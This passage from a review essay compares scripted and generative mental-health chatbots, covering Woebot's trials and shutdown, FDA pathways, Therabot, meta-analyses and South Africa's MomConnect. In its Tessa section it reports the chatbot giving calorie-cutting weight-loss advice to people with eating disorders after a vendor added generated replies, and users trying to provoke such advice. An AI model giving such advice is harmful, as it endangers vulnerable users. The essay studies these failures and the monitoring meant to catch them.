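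The proposal did somewhat better at isolating what an agent adds. Because the coach was an optional extra, the team could compare the same course with and without it, which Provoost and colleagues had found almost nobody doing in 2017. But the trial tested the coach's face, changing expressions, feedback and motivational exercises together, so it could not show which of them, if any, were worth keeping. Under the protocol, the team planned to ask users about their bond with the coach and whether they would rather have taken the course without it. Amarti and colleagues do not report the answers, which might have helped explain the result.

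The argument holds up best on safety, though only in part. The team could check the coach's whole script in advance, and Provoost and colleagues had hoped this would open the way to trials with clinical populations. But their own trial excluded people with more severe depression, so it provides no evidence about the patients for whom a mistake would matter most. A team also cannot tell from reading a script how people will react to it. One participant stopped because the app's reminders about low mood made them feel worse.

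## Woebot: trial results without a route into routine care

The Moodbuster Lite coach came from a research group, and such groups often lack the money and staff to keep an app running after a trial. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, cite a review that found only five apps supported by randomised trials, none of them commercially available in January 2014. They therefore tested Woebot, a chatbot built by a San Francisco start-up that Alison Darcy had founded.

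Woebot's dialogue was mostly scripted. It ran on Facebook Messenger at first and later as a smartphone app. Its task, self-help for depression and anxiety, was fairly broad. The company, by then called Woebot Health, closed the app on June 30, 2025.

### How a session worked

A session in the 2017 version took between 90 seconds and ten minutes. Woebot opened with a question such as "What's going on in your world right now?" and then asked the user to give their mood as a word or an emoji. It then presented an idea from cognitive behavioural therapy in a short video or a word game. One game taught users to spot cognitive distortions, misleading habits of thought such as treating one setback as proof of total failure. Woebot sent a message every day or two to start a new conversation, followed up on the user's goals and produced a weekly chart of their moods.

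Woebot's replies came from a decision tree. If a user reported feeling lonely, the program followed the branch for loneliness and displayed a line that began "I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely". Users could tap a suggested answer or type their own. At some points, software interpreted typed text, but only to select the next branch.

On the first day, Woebot described itself as closer to a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than to a person, and told users that a psychologist was monitoring the service, though not in real time. Users who reported suicidal thoughts or self-harm automatically received helpline numbers, so escalation depended on them calling.

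### The student trial

In early 2017, Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 through social media. They randomly assigned 34 to Woebot and 36 to a National Institute of Mental Health e-book about depression in college students. After about two weeks, the average PHQ-9 score, adjusted for starting scores, was 11.1 in the Woebot group and 13.7 in the e-book group, which the team reports as an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Students checked in with Woebot 12 times on average, far more regularly than people used Help4Mood or Moodbuster Lite.

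The depression result is weaker than it looks. The e-book group lost 31% of its participants and the Woebot group lost 9%, so the team had to estimate the missing scores. Participants knew which product they had received, and the team could not check how many had read the e-book. The e-book also contained no cognitive behavioural therapy, so the benefit might have come from the therapy content rather than the conversation. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend an interactive online course as a fairer comparison.

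The changes on individual PHQ-9 questions are also odd for a depression treatment. In the Woebot group, restlessness or slowed movement improved the most by far (2.09 standard deviations), while "feeling down" hardly changed (0.14). Darcy had a financial interest in the result, and the company covered the payments to participants. A two-week feasibility study with no later follow-up could not establish that Woebot worked, although none of this shows that it was ineffective.

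### A harder comparison

In 2021, Gutu and colleagues published a trial with 95 adults who had depression or anxiety. According to Bhattacharya and Pissurlenkar, after two weeks people using Woebot had improved no more than people who received simpler support such as regular emails. More Woebot users dropped out, which Gutu and colleagues thought might reflect the limited content of chatbots at the time.

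If the 95 people were in two equal groups, this trial had only a little better than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, so it doesn't refute the first one. But the pattern is common. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems* (Gaffney, Mansell and Tai, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of various agents. In five controlled studies, the agent reduced distress more than an inactive comparison, such as a waiting list. In the three studies that compared an agent with another activity, the agent had no clear advantage.

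### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Whether software counts as a device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is generally a device, while software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software that counts as a device. A company might therefore be able to offer a decision tree for coping with everyday stress without the FDA's permission, but need permission to market the same tree as a treatment for depression.

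According to the Digital Medicine Society's *Woebot Case Study*, Woebot Health offered non-prescription versions of its chatbot for adults, adolescents and new mothers, none of which the FDA had evaluated or cleared. The company also developed prescription products that would need the FDA's permission.

A company with a therapy app usually seeks that permission in one of two ways. If a similar device is already on the market, the company can apply for clearance by showing that its app is "substantially equivalent", meaning about as safe and effective for the same purpose. If nothing similar exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the new device and sets requirements for later ones of the same type.

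In 2017 the FDA authorized reSET, Pear Therapeutics' app for substance use disorders, through its De Novo route. Makers of later therapy apps of this type must supply clinical data showing that the software delivers a valid therapy, document and test the software, and give doctors and patients a summary of the evidence. The FDA also expects patients to use these apps alongside treatment from a clinician.

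In May 2021, Woebot Health announced that the FDA had granted breakthrough designation to WB001, an eight-week prescription version of Woebot for postpartum depression. The designation is for devices that might treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. It gives the company more contact with FDA staff, including early advice on trial design, and puts its application ahead of others in the queue.

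A company with a breakthrough designation must still show that its device is safe and effective before selling it, and the designation doesn't oblige insurers to pay for it. Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, planned to cover breakthrough devices automatically once the FDA authorised them, but officials withdrew the rule in 2021 before it took effect.

### Seven women at eight sites

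Woebot Health had begun testing WB001 before the designation. The company's *Pivotal Test* recruited 83 women with postpartum depression and compared the chatbot with an educational app. The study finished in August 2021, but its registry entry, last updated in November 2022, contains no results.

Woebot Health then started a stricter trial, registered as *Study Evaluating the Efficacy and Safety of a Digital Therapeutic*. Women had to be within 92 days of giving birth, have mild to moderate depression, already be receiving treatment and attend a screening visit in person. The company listed eight sites in five states, opened the trial in November 2022 and ended it in May 2023, when only seven women had joined. The reason listed in the registry is "Internal company decision". The company also terminated *Digital Therapeutic vs Educational App for Depression Among Adolescents*, a trial of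 a second product, WB002.

A larger postpartum trial tested a separate version that also lacked FDA clearance. Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues (2026), in *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety*, recruited women through a research app rather than clinics. In about a year, 296 women consented, and the team removed 580 fraudulent accounts. The much faster recruitment suggests that in-person screening and requiring participants to already be in treatment slowed the WB001 trial, though the company may have had other reasons for stopping it.

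Ajayi and colleagues analysed data from 267 women, 144 with Woebot and 123 on a waiting list. Only 97 had at least mild symptoms of depression at the start. Among these 97, the average score on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, fell by 0.7 points with Woebot and did not change on the waiting list. The difference was not statistically significant. After adjustment for the women's backgrounds and treatment, the estimated benefit was one point, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points better to 0.7 points worse.

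Perceived stress fell more with Woebot, by 1.6 points on a 40-point scale, but this was one of several exploratory outcomes. Women gave the program a median satisfaction score of 26 out of 32, but half of them used it on nine days or fewer in eight weeks.

The trial was supposed to have 450 participants. The sponsor ended enrolment early, saying that the study had already met its diversity target and that stopping would bring results sooner. Stopping early also left the trial too small for a firm conclusion about depression.

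### Who pays for a therapy app

A company can sell an app that the FDA has cleared, but insurers don't have to pay for it. In the United States, private insurers and the state Medicaid programs for people on low incomes decide for themselves what to cover. They may want evidence that the FDA does not require, such as proof that an app reduces other medical costs. If a doctor prescribes an app that the patient's insurer won't cover, the company earns nothing unless the patient pays.

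Pear Therapeutics had regulatory clearance for its products but still filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, which its chief executive blamed on insurers' reluctance to pay. Woebot Health ended the WB001 trial the following month. No public evidence links the two events, but Pear's failure would have been discouraging to any company about to spend heavily on seeking clearance.

Payment has since become somewhat easier. In January 2025, Medicare introduced billing codes that let clinicians charge for supplying a cleared mental health app and for time spent managing its use. Regional contractors set the app's price. Few new mothers are on Medicare, however, so WB001 would still have depended mainly on Medicaid and private insurers.

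The other option is to sell a non-prescription app to organisations. Woebot had many individual users, but they could use the app for free. *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, a 2021 company study, reports 177,212 registrations in two periods totalling about six months. The company later restricted the app to people with an access code from a healthcare provider or employer, according to a TED AI Show episode on therapy chatbots.

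Woebot's customers included two health systems, Akron Children's and Virtua Health, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Some patients could therefore reach Woebot through a health service, which is not true of most chatbots in the research literature. But such contracts depend on each customer's budget, and these did not keep the app open.

### The company's reasons, and the FDA's position on generative chatbots

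*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. She also argued that AI was moving faster than the FDA could regulate it (STAT, *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down*, 2025). By 2025, people could talk to general-purpose chatbots far more fluent than Woebot. A company that wanted to offer a language model as a treatment for depression had no cleared product as a precedent.

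The FDA took up the question in November 2025, four months after Woebot closed. It presented its Digital Health Advisory Committee with a hypothetical patient who had major depression and kept refusing therapy, but was willing to try software, described as a prescription device built on a large language model. According to the law firm Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025), the committee made recommendations on evidence before sale, monitoring afterwards, labelling and integration into clinical care. In the FDA's record of the meeting, one speaker lists the hazards as missed crises, misinterpreted symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content.

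The FDA does not have to follow the committee's advice. As of December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have issued binding rules specifically for generative therapy devices. A developer would still have to work out with the agency, case by case, how much evidence is enough and which changes to the model would require a new application.

### Did regulation stop an effective product?

Darcy's account is credible about the company's costs. A trial with clinic visits and blinded assessors is expensive, and seven participants in six months is a very slow start. But the app that closed in 2025 was the non-prescription one, which the company had offered to the public without FDA clearance since 2017. Regulation could have contributed to its closure only indirectly, by making it harder to develop a product that might have earned more.

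The FDA's requirements were also achievable. *FDA Clears Digital Therapeutic for the Treatment of Postpartum Depression* reports that the agency cleared MamaLift Plus, a rival app for the same condition from Curio Digital Therapeutics. Like WB001, it is an eight-week prescription program for use under a clinician's supervision. The FDA probably never rejected WB001, because Woebot Health abandoned the main trial long before it could have supported an application.

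It is also unclear whether Woebot was effective. After the student trial, neither the comparison with simpler support nor the 2026 postpartum trial found a clear benefit for depression. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes short-term falls in depression across 14 studies of such chatbots, so a modest benefit is plausible, but an insurer would probably have wanted more than that. The company may have known about the weak postpartum result before it closed the app, since the last participants would have finished in about May 2024.

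The evidence about income is less direct, because Woebot Health was private and did not publish its accounts. The money it raised included $8 million in 2018 and $90 million in 2021, so it could afford to begin the trials, but it seems to have lacked a buyer whose payments would justify finishing them. Thin evidence and uncertain income therefore explain the closure better than regulation alone. The two are connected, because the large trials that the company avoided or cut short were also its best chance of persuading insurers. Darcy's complaint has more force for a generative Woebot, because the company could not be sure what the FDA would accept for that version.

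### What the script made easier

Woebot's script helped most at the beginning. With it, the company had a working product in 2017, years before language models were good enough for the task, and the decision tree stayed the same throughout the student trial.

Clinicians could also check every line in advance, but an approved line may not suit everyone who receives it. The journalist Karen Brown (2021) quotes Woebot telling a user with a relationship problem that they must "accept 100% of the responsibility for changing the relationship". A psychologist might approve that sentence with arguments about housework in mind, but it could harm a user whose partner is violent, unless an earlier question had directed them to a different branch.

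Woebot's scripted dialogue also handled users' replies poorly. In the student trial, ten participants complained that Woebot misunderstood them or became confused by unexpected answers, and four mentioned conversations that looped. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week trial in 2023 in which the company randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted or a partly generative Woebot. Users confirmed that the scripted version had understood their problem in 69% of cases, compared with 98% for the partly generative one. Satisfaction was about the same in both groups.

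Safety checks took more work with the generative version. Software screened what users typed and what the model wrote, and after the trial two people assessed each of the 2,207 generated replies. The team found no medical advice, diagnoses or other breaches of its rules. But when one user mentioned being hungover, the model replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories", which the team judged undesirable even though it broke no rules. Reviewing every reply this way was feasible for 81 users over two weeks but would be very expensive for Woebot's hundreds of thousands of registered users.

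A scripted chatbot also lasts longer than a generative one. The generative version of Woebot ran on two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001, and OpenAI had retired both by the time the trial was published in May 2025. To seek clearance for that version, the company would have had to move it to a newer model and probably test it again. The company could have kept the scripted version running unchanged for as long as someone paid for the servers and staff.

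## Tessa: scripted and generated replies compared

Woebot Health wrote Woebot's script and controlled the software that displayed it. University researchers wrote and tested the script for Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, but another company ran it on its own platform. That company added generated replies in 2022, and in May 2023 users reported that Tessa had given them weight-loss advice.

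Tessa started out close to the low-tech ideal. Its dialogue was scripted, and it used simple channels, first SMS or Facebook Messenger and later a website chat box. It had the narrow task of lowering the risk of eating disorders in young women who did not yet have one.

### The program and its trial

Tessa delivered Body Positive, an automated version of an online course called Student Bodies. The original course worked better with a human moderator, but moderators cost too much for a program meant to reach many people. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) describe how they tried to automate some of the moderator's work. They wrote an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and critical comments, and users worked through them in a fixed order. Tessa ran on a platform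 from X2AI, later renamed Cass.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, ten times as many people as in Woebot's student trial. According to the medical news site MDedge, the women were 21 on average, and 352 were given the chatbot while 348 were put on a waiting list. Concern about weight and shape fell more with the chatbot, by 0.20 standard deviations after three months and 0.19 after six. Overall eating-disorder symptoms also fell more with the chatbot at three months, but not at six. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far they had adopted a thin ideal.

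Tessa may also have prevented some eating disorders in the trial. After six months, the odds of remaining below the threshold for a disorder were 2.1 times as high with the chatbot as on the waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.6). Because the trial compared Tessa only with a waiting list, it could not show whether the conversations worked better than the same material on a web page.

### What the script missed

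Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa 52,129 messages, and Chan and colleagues read the transcripts to find faults. The most common problem was that the script lacked suitable replies to answers its writers had not expected. In one exercise, Tessa prompted users to list things that made them feel good about themselves. When one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

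In another exercise, a user recalled feeling best about their body when they were underweight, and Tessa praised them for recognising a moment of confidence. Both replies suit the answers the writers expected, but not the messages they were matched to. Nobody can fully check for such mismatches by reading the script.

The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. It also used X2AI's software to classify messages as positive, negative or unclear, to select more suitable replies. These changes made mismatched replies less harmful but did not make the program better at interpreting what users meant. When one user gave "Don't eat" as a healthy-eating goal, Tessa's original reply congratulated them on their hard work. The revised reply only thanked users for thinking about the question, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it still did not address the dangerous goal.

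The program could also raise false alarms. One user wrote that they were "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative talk about their body. The phrase triggered the platform's suicide check, and the conversation looped until the user wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good.

Tessa used AI to classify messages, and Chan and colleagues call it a hybrid. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this classifier means Tessa was never truly rule-based, and cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence. But that reply was a stock line, and the classifier was part of the remedy for it. The important point for safety is that the classifier, like the one in the Moodbuster Lite coach, could only choose among approved replies.

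The repairs seem to have worked reasonably well. From March 10, 2020, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months. Chan and colleagues recommended continuing these reviews even after a program is finished, because later changes could introduce new faults.

### Weight-loss advice on a charity's website

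The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had helped fund Tessa's development, began offering the chatbot on its website in February 2022. Cass ran the program for free. NEDA intended it for visitors at risk of an eating disorder, not for those who appeared to have one already.

On March 31, 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the line and "begin to pivot" to automated support from Tessa. The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023) reports that callers had been waiting up to seven days for a response. According to WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023), the helpline's staff had voted to unionise days before they were laid off. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said the charity had never meant Tessa to replace the helpline. News of the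 closure drew users to Tessa from outside the group it was designed for.

One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* recounts that she asked whether she could lose weight safely without triggering her disorder. Tessa said she could and recommended cutting calories to reach a weekly weight-loss target. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, received similar advice. Doctors told the Journal that such a target could be safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not for someone with a disorder such as anorexia.

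NEDA took Tessa offline on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell supplied screenshots. People had exchanged 25,000 messages with the program over the preceding holiday weekend, many of them to test it. Cass judged that about 25 of these messages, or one in 1,000, contained unhealthy advice. That error rate is low for many purposes, but even one piece of diet advice could harm Tessa's users.

### How generated text got into a scripted program

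The explanations changed over time. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, NEDA blamed "bad actors" for tricking the program, and Thompson insisted that Cass's arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". She quoted Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, as saying he was still trying to find out how "a closed system" had produced such advice.

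Rauws then told The Wall Street Journal (*How a Chatbot Went Rogue*, 2023) that Cass had added a generative component to its chatbots, including Tessa, in 2022. In Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), he described it as an "enhanced question and answer feature" that came with a systems upgrade.

The researchers' paper suggests how the feature could reach users. Their eight conversations had always run inside X2AI's wider platform, whose own functions included one that recognised and answered questions, and a question mark could trigger it. Cass probably upgraded or replaced that function. If so, any question from a user could bring up a generated answer, even if the eight conversations stayed exactly as the researchers wrote them. Tessa's task would then no longer have been narrow, because users could ask about anything.

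Rauws said that Cass had restricted the feature to authoritative sources and attached disclaimers to its answers. Neither safeguard addressed the problem. The diet advice was fairly conventional, so a model could have drawn it from a respectable source on general health, and a disclaimer does little for someone if such advice reinforces their disorder.

In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Rauws says that this wording was scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team, says that her team did not write it. If both are right, someone had changed or added to the researchers' script.

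### Who should have noticed

Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson says Cass never told NEDA about the upgrade and that the charity would have refused it. *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), a paper on generative AI and eating disorders, follows NEDA's version. Outsiders cannot settle the legal question without the contract. But Cass knew about the change and had the clearest responsibility to make sure NEDA understood and accepted it.

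NEDA also had reason to look more closely. Thompson told the Journal that 5,200 people had used Tessa before the holiday weekend without complaining to NEDA. But NEDA itself had passed on Ostroff's screenshots, which is hard to reconcile with that account. Rauws says NEDA also reported an unsuitable generated answer in early 2023. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means.

Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development and did not know how the diet advice had got into it. The people best able to recognise harmful replies had therefore moved on, and users found the problem instead. Continued monitoring need not have taken much time. Tessa had 5,200 users at NEDA over about 15 months, roughly a quarter more per month than the researchers had during their review. At the researchers' pace, reading all the transcripts would have taken around 13 hours a month.

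The Tessa case therefore weakens the safety argument for scripts but does not refute it. Clinicians can approve a script before anyone uses it, but their approval covers only that version, and only if the platform cannot display anything else. A charity that relies on this approval needs the right to refuse changes to the software, and somebody has to keep checking what users receive.

NEDA said it would bring Tessa back as a rule-based program. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) write that, as far as they knew, Tessa had not returned to public use as of July 2026. Their own scripted chatbot, JEM, has been available on an Australian university's website since January 2023 and on a Canadian charity's since September 2024. If JEM cannot match a typed message to a prepared answer, it directs the user to its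 buttons and lists crisis services. This avoids some of Tessa's misplaced praise but offers less conversation.

JEM had 8,194 sessions across the two countries in its first six months, and users reported no harm. But Sharp and colleagues did not test its efficacy in a randomised trial before releasing it, and the 230 people who completed the main survey were self-selected. Use is also anonymous, so the team could not follow up anyone who left upset.

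### The Therabot trial

The strongest evidence for generated replies comes from Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College in the United States. Nicholas Jacobson, who led its development, had also worked on Tessa. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults recruited through online advertisements. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

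By the end of the trial, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, and anxiety symptoms by 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image had fallen by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. These percentages are changes within the Therabot group, and people on the waiting list improved too. Over eight weeks, depression scores fell by an average of 7.9 points with Therabot and 4.2 points on the waiting list. Compared with the waiting list, the published effects range from about 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations across the three conditions, which is large for a chatbot.

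People in the Therabot group also kept using the program. Ninety-five per cent tried it, and on average they sent 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

Jacobson's explanation in Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* is that many people have several problems at once, such as drinking to relieve social anxiety, and a scripted program has to deal with each separately. A generative chatbot can respond to the combination. It can also respond to an answer like "Don't eat", while Tessa's writers could not have anticipated every way of phrasing it. This is a serious argument against scripts, because missing what a patient means is a safety problem as well as an annoyance.

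### The people watching Therabot

A separate model checked Therabot users' messages for signs of crisis. If it detected any, the app displayed a flashing button for emergency services and helplines, and a member of staff called or texted the user. The chatbot continued the conversation because Jacobson thought cutting people off could make matters worse. Clinicians and researchers also reviewed the chatbot's replies and contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate.

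Therabot's staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct its replies, for example when it gave medical advice. The 106 users sent about 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,000 messages. Cass put the rate of harmful messages during Tessa's final weekend at one in 1,000. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the teams used different criteria and many of Tessa's users were trying to provoke diet advice. Therabot also made errors, but its staff were there to find and correct them, while Tessa depended on users to complain.

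The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with its monitoring team. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, warns that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. Reviewing alerts alone becomes a large task as a service grows. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot of another generative chatbot, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found none that required contacting the user. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would have to review alerts set off by 8,000 of them.

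The Therabot trial, like Tessa's, compared the chatbot with a waiting list. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with an active treatment, and *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* recommends larger trials with active comparisons. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Jacobson and Heinz have co-founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot into use, so they now have a financial interest in the results. In July 2026, Therabot was still in beta testing, and several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start.

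Therabot has also been tested far more thoroughly than most chatbots of its kind. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of other counselling chatbots built on language models. None of the studies reported a registered randomised trial, and only three mentioned possible harms at all.

Fitzsimmons-Craft has become more open to generative chatbots. After Tessa's withdrawal, she said that people could not yet trust AI for sound mental-health advice. Two years later, in *From Skepticism to Support*, Jacobson, Lampe and Fitzsimmons-Craft (2025) argued that AI built by specialists can help people at risk of eating disorders. General-purpose AI, they said, often produces harmful content when prompted about eating disorders.

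### What the meta-analyses compare

A meta-analysis by Du and colleagues pooled the results of 15 studies from 2020 to 2025 to estimate average effects, separately for scripted chatbots and those built on language models. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive numbers favour the chatbot.

| Outcome | Scripted chatbots | Generative chatbots |
|---|---|---|
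| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The generative chatbots have higher average effects, but their intervals are so wide that the true effect could be anything from substantial harm to a very large benefit. Only the scripted chatbots' effect on depression is statistically significant, and only barely. These results do not show that scripted chatbots work better than generative ones, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference between them.

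The comparison is also indirect. The studies compared chatbots with waiting lists, reading material or human care, so the scripted and generative chatbots were tested with different participants and against different alternatives. Four of the five authors work for a company, Beijing Yuxin Technology, though their conclusion does not strongly favour either design. They describe scripted chatbots as modestly effective for depression and call for more research on language models.

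Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, pooled 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants. Chatbots that generated at least some of their replies reduced mental health problems by an average of 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.004 to 0.59). They excluded trials in which the comparison group also had a chatbot, so their analysis cannot show whether generated replies work better than scripted ones.

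The 14 trials also differed widely. One used ChatGPT to help explain knee surgery to patients, and another measured anxiety among students practising English with a chatbot. The prediction interval, the likely range of the true effect in a similar new trial, runs from −0.85 to 1.67. The average effect of 0.30 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular chatbot.

A more recent meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found that depression improved by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies, but anxiety did not improve across eight. Du and colleagues' anxiety estimate for scripted chatbots was not significant either, and Woebot's student trial had the same pattern, so chatbots' benefits for depression may not extend to anxiety.

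### Trials from 2026

Some newer trials used the active comparisons that earlier ones lacked. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a structured generative therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. Depression fell significantly more with either chatbot than with assessments alone, but other outcomes did not differ significantly. The therapy chatbot did slightly better than ChatGPT, but the difference could be due to chance. A larger trial might confirm that the therapeutic design has an advantage.

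ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a study with a tougher comparison, face-to-face group therapy. After 12 weeks, distressed university students using a conversational AI platform had lower anxiety scores than those in group therapy. This is encouraging for chatbots in general, but it does not show whether generated replies work better than scripted ones.

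Results were less favourable for new and expectant mothers. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year, much longer than Therabot's eight weeks. This finding fits the weak result of the postpartum Woebot trial. Generated replies do not seem to guarantee a benefit for this group.

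Uncontrolled studies can make generative chatbots look better than they are. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults using a Slingshot AI chatbot, with no control group. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, about as much as the largest effect in the Therabot trial, but 57% of participants were in a group that did not respond.

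### Language models inside fixed limits

After the 2022 upgrade, Tessa gave both scripted and generated replies. The generative feature ran alongside the script, and users could reach it by asking a question. A safer hybrid would use fixed rules in the script to control when the model may write and on which topics.

In the generative version of Woebot, one classifier checked each user message for signs of self-harm or violence. If it found any, the program offered helplines and did not send the message to the language model. Another classifier checked whether the message was relevant to the exercise, and if it was not, the program steered the user back. The model then wrote a reply under instructions that included not diagnosing or giving medical advice. Further software checked the reply for banned words and harmful content before the user saw it.

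Campellone and colleagues tested these limits with 42 invented users before the trial. During the trial, the generative version recognised users' problems more accurately, but both groups rated their bond with the chatbot at 3.9 out of 5. Users of the generative version also had slightly fewer sessions, averaging 10.7 compared with 12.7. The trial was the most direct comparison of the two designs, but it did not measure symptoms, and every author worked for Woebot Health.

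Limbic, a British company, has tested a language model with an added "cognitive layer" for delivering therapy. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety each had one text-based session. The combined system scored higher than both licensed therapists and language models alone. This is good evidence that added structure can improve how a model conducts a session. But Limbic designed the trial, and a high score for one session does not show that patients get better.

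A small trial suggests that structure may also help people stick with a program. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) tested a structured generative program for practising mindfulness skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage strong emotions. The researchers randomly assigned 45 students to this program, a general-purpose chatbot with fewer limits on its conversation, or a static web page. Adherence was 71% with the structured program, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general-purpose chatbot. These differences are only suggestive because each group had about 15 students.

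## MomConnect and text-message services at national scale

The strongest case for a simple channel is MomConnect, a messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers run by South Africa's National Department of Health. Staff at public antenatal clinics sign women up during visits they would be making anyway, whereas people had to find Woebot and Tessa for themselves, usually through an app store, an advertisement or a website. MomConnect began in August 2014 with text messages that any mobile phone could receive, and more than five million women have since registered.

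### From the clinic to the help desk

After a nurse confirms the pregnancy, the woman registers by phone. The South African National Department of Health's registration card, *What is MomConnect?* (2025), lists three ways to do this: dialling a short code, scanning a QR code or sending the word "join" on WhatsApp. All three require a six-digit code from the clinic. Dialling the short code opens a USSD menu, a set of text options that works over the phone network without an internet connection. Registration and messages are free. According to *Appropriation of mHealth Interventions for Maternal Health Care in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a woman without a phone can have the messages sent to an acquaintance's phone.

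Software then sends one to three messages a week, timed to the stage of pregnancy. They cover subjects such as diet, high blood pressure, labour, breastfeeding and immunisation. One sample message reminds the user of her 30-week check-up, and another explains that the health worker will weigh her and feel her abdomen. The messages now continue until the child is two.

A woman can reply to any message with a question, a compliment or a complaint. According to the Million Lives Club, which promotes innovations with a wide reach, replies go to a help desk at the health department. The staff, including one midwife, choose an answer from a library of common ones or write their own. The South African National Department of Health's *How does it work?* describes the current system, in which software first suggests answers to common questions and staff handle the rest.

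Staff pass complaints and compliments about clinics to local coordinators, who take them up with the clinic. *Digital health in South Africa* (Pillay and Motsoaledi, 2018), the health department's own overview, reports more than 14,000 compliments and 1,450 complaints by December 2017. It also describes a test in which software used keywords and word patterns to pick out rare but serious messages, such as reports of abuse during childbirth, so that staff could answer those first.

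### Is MomConnect a chatbot?

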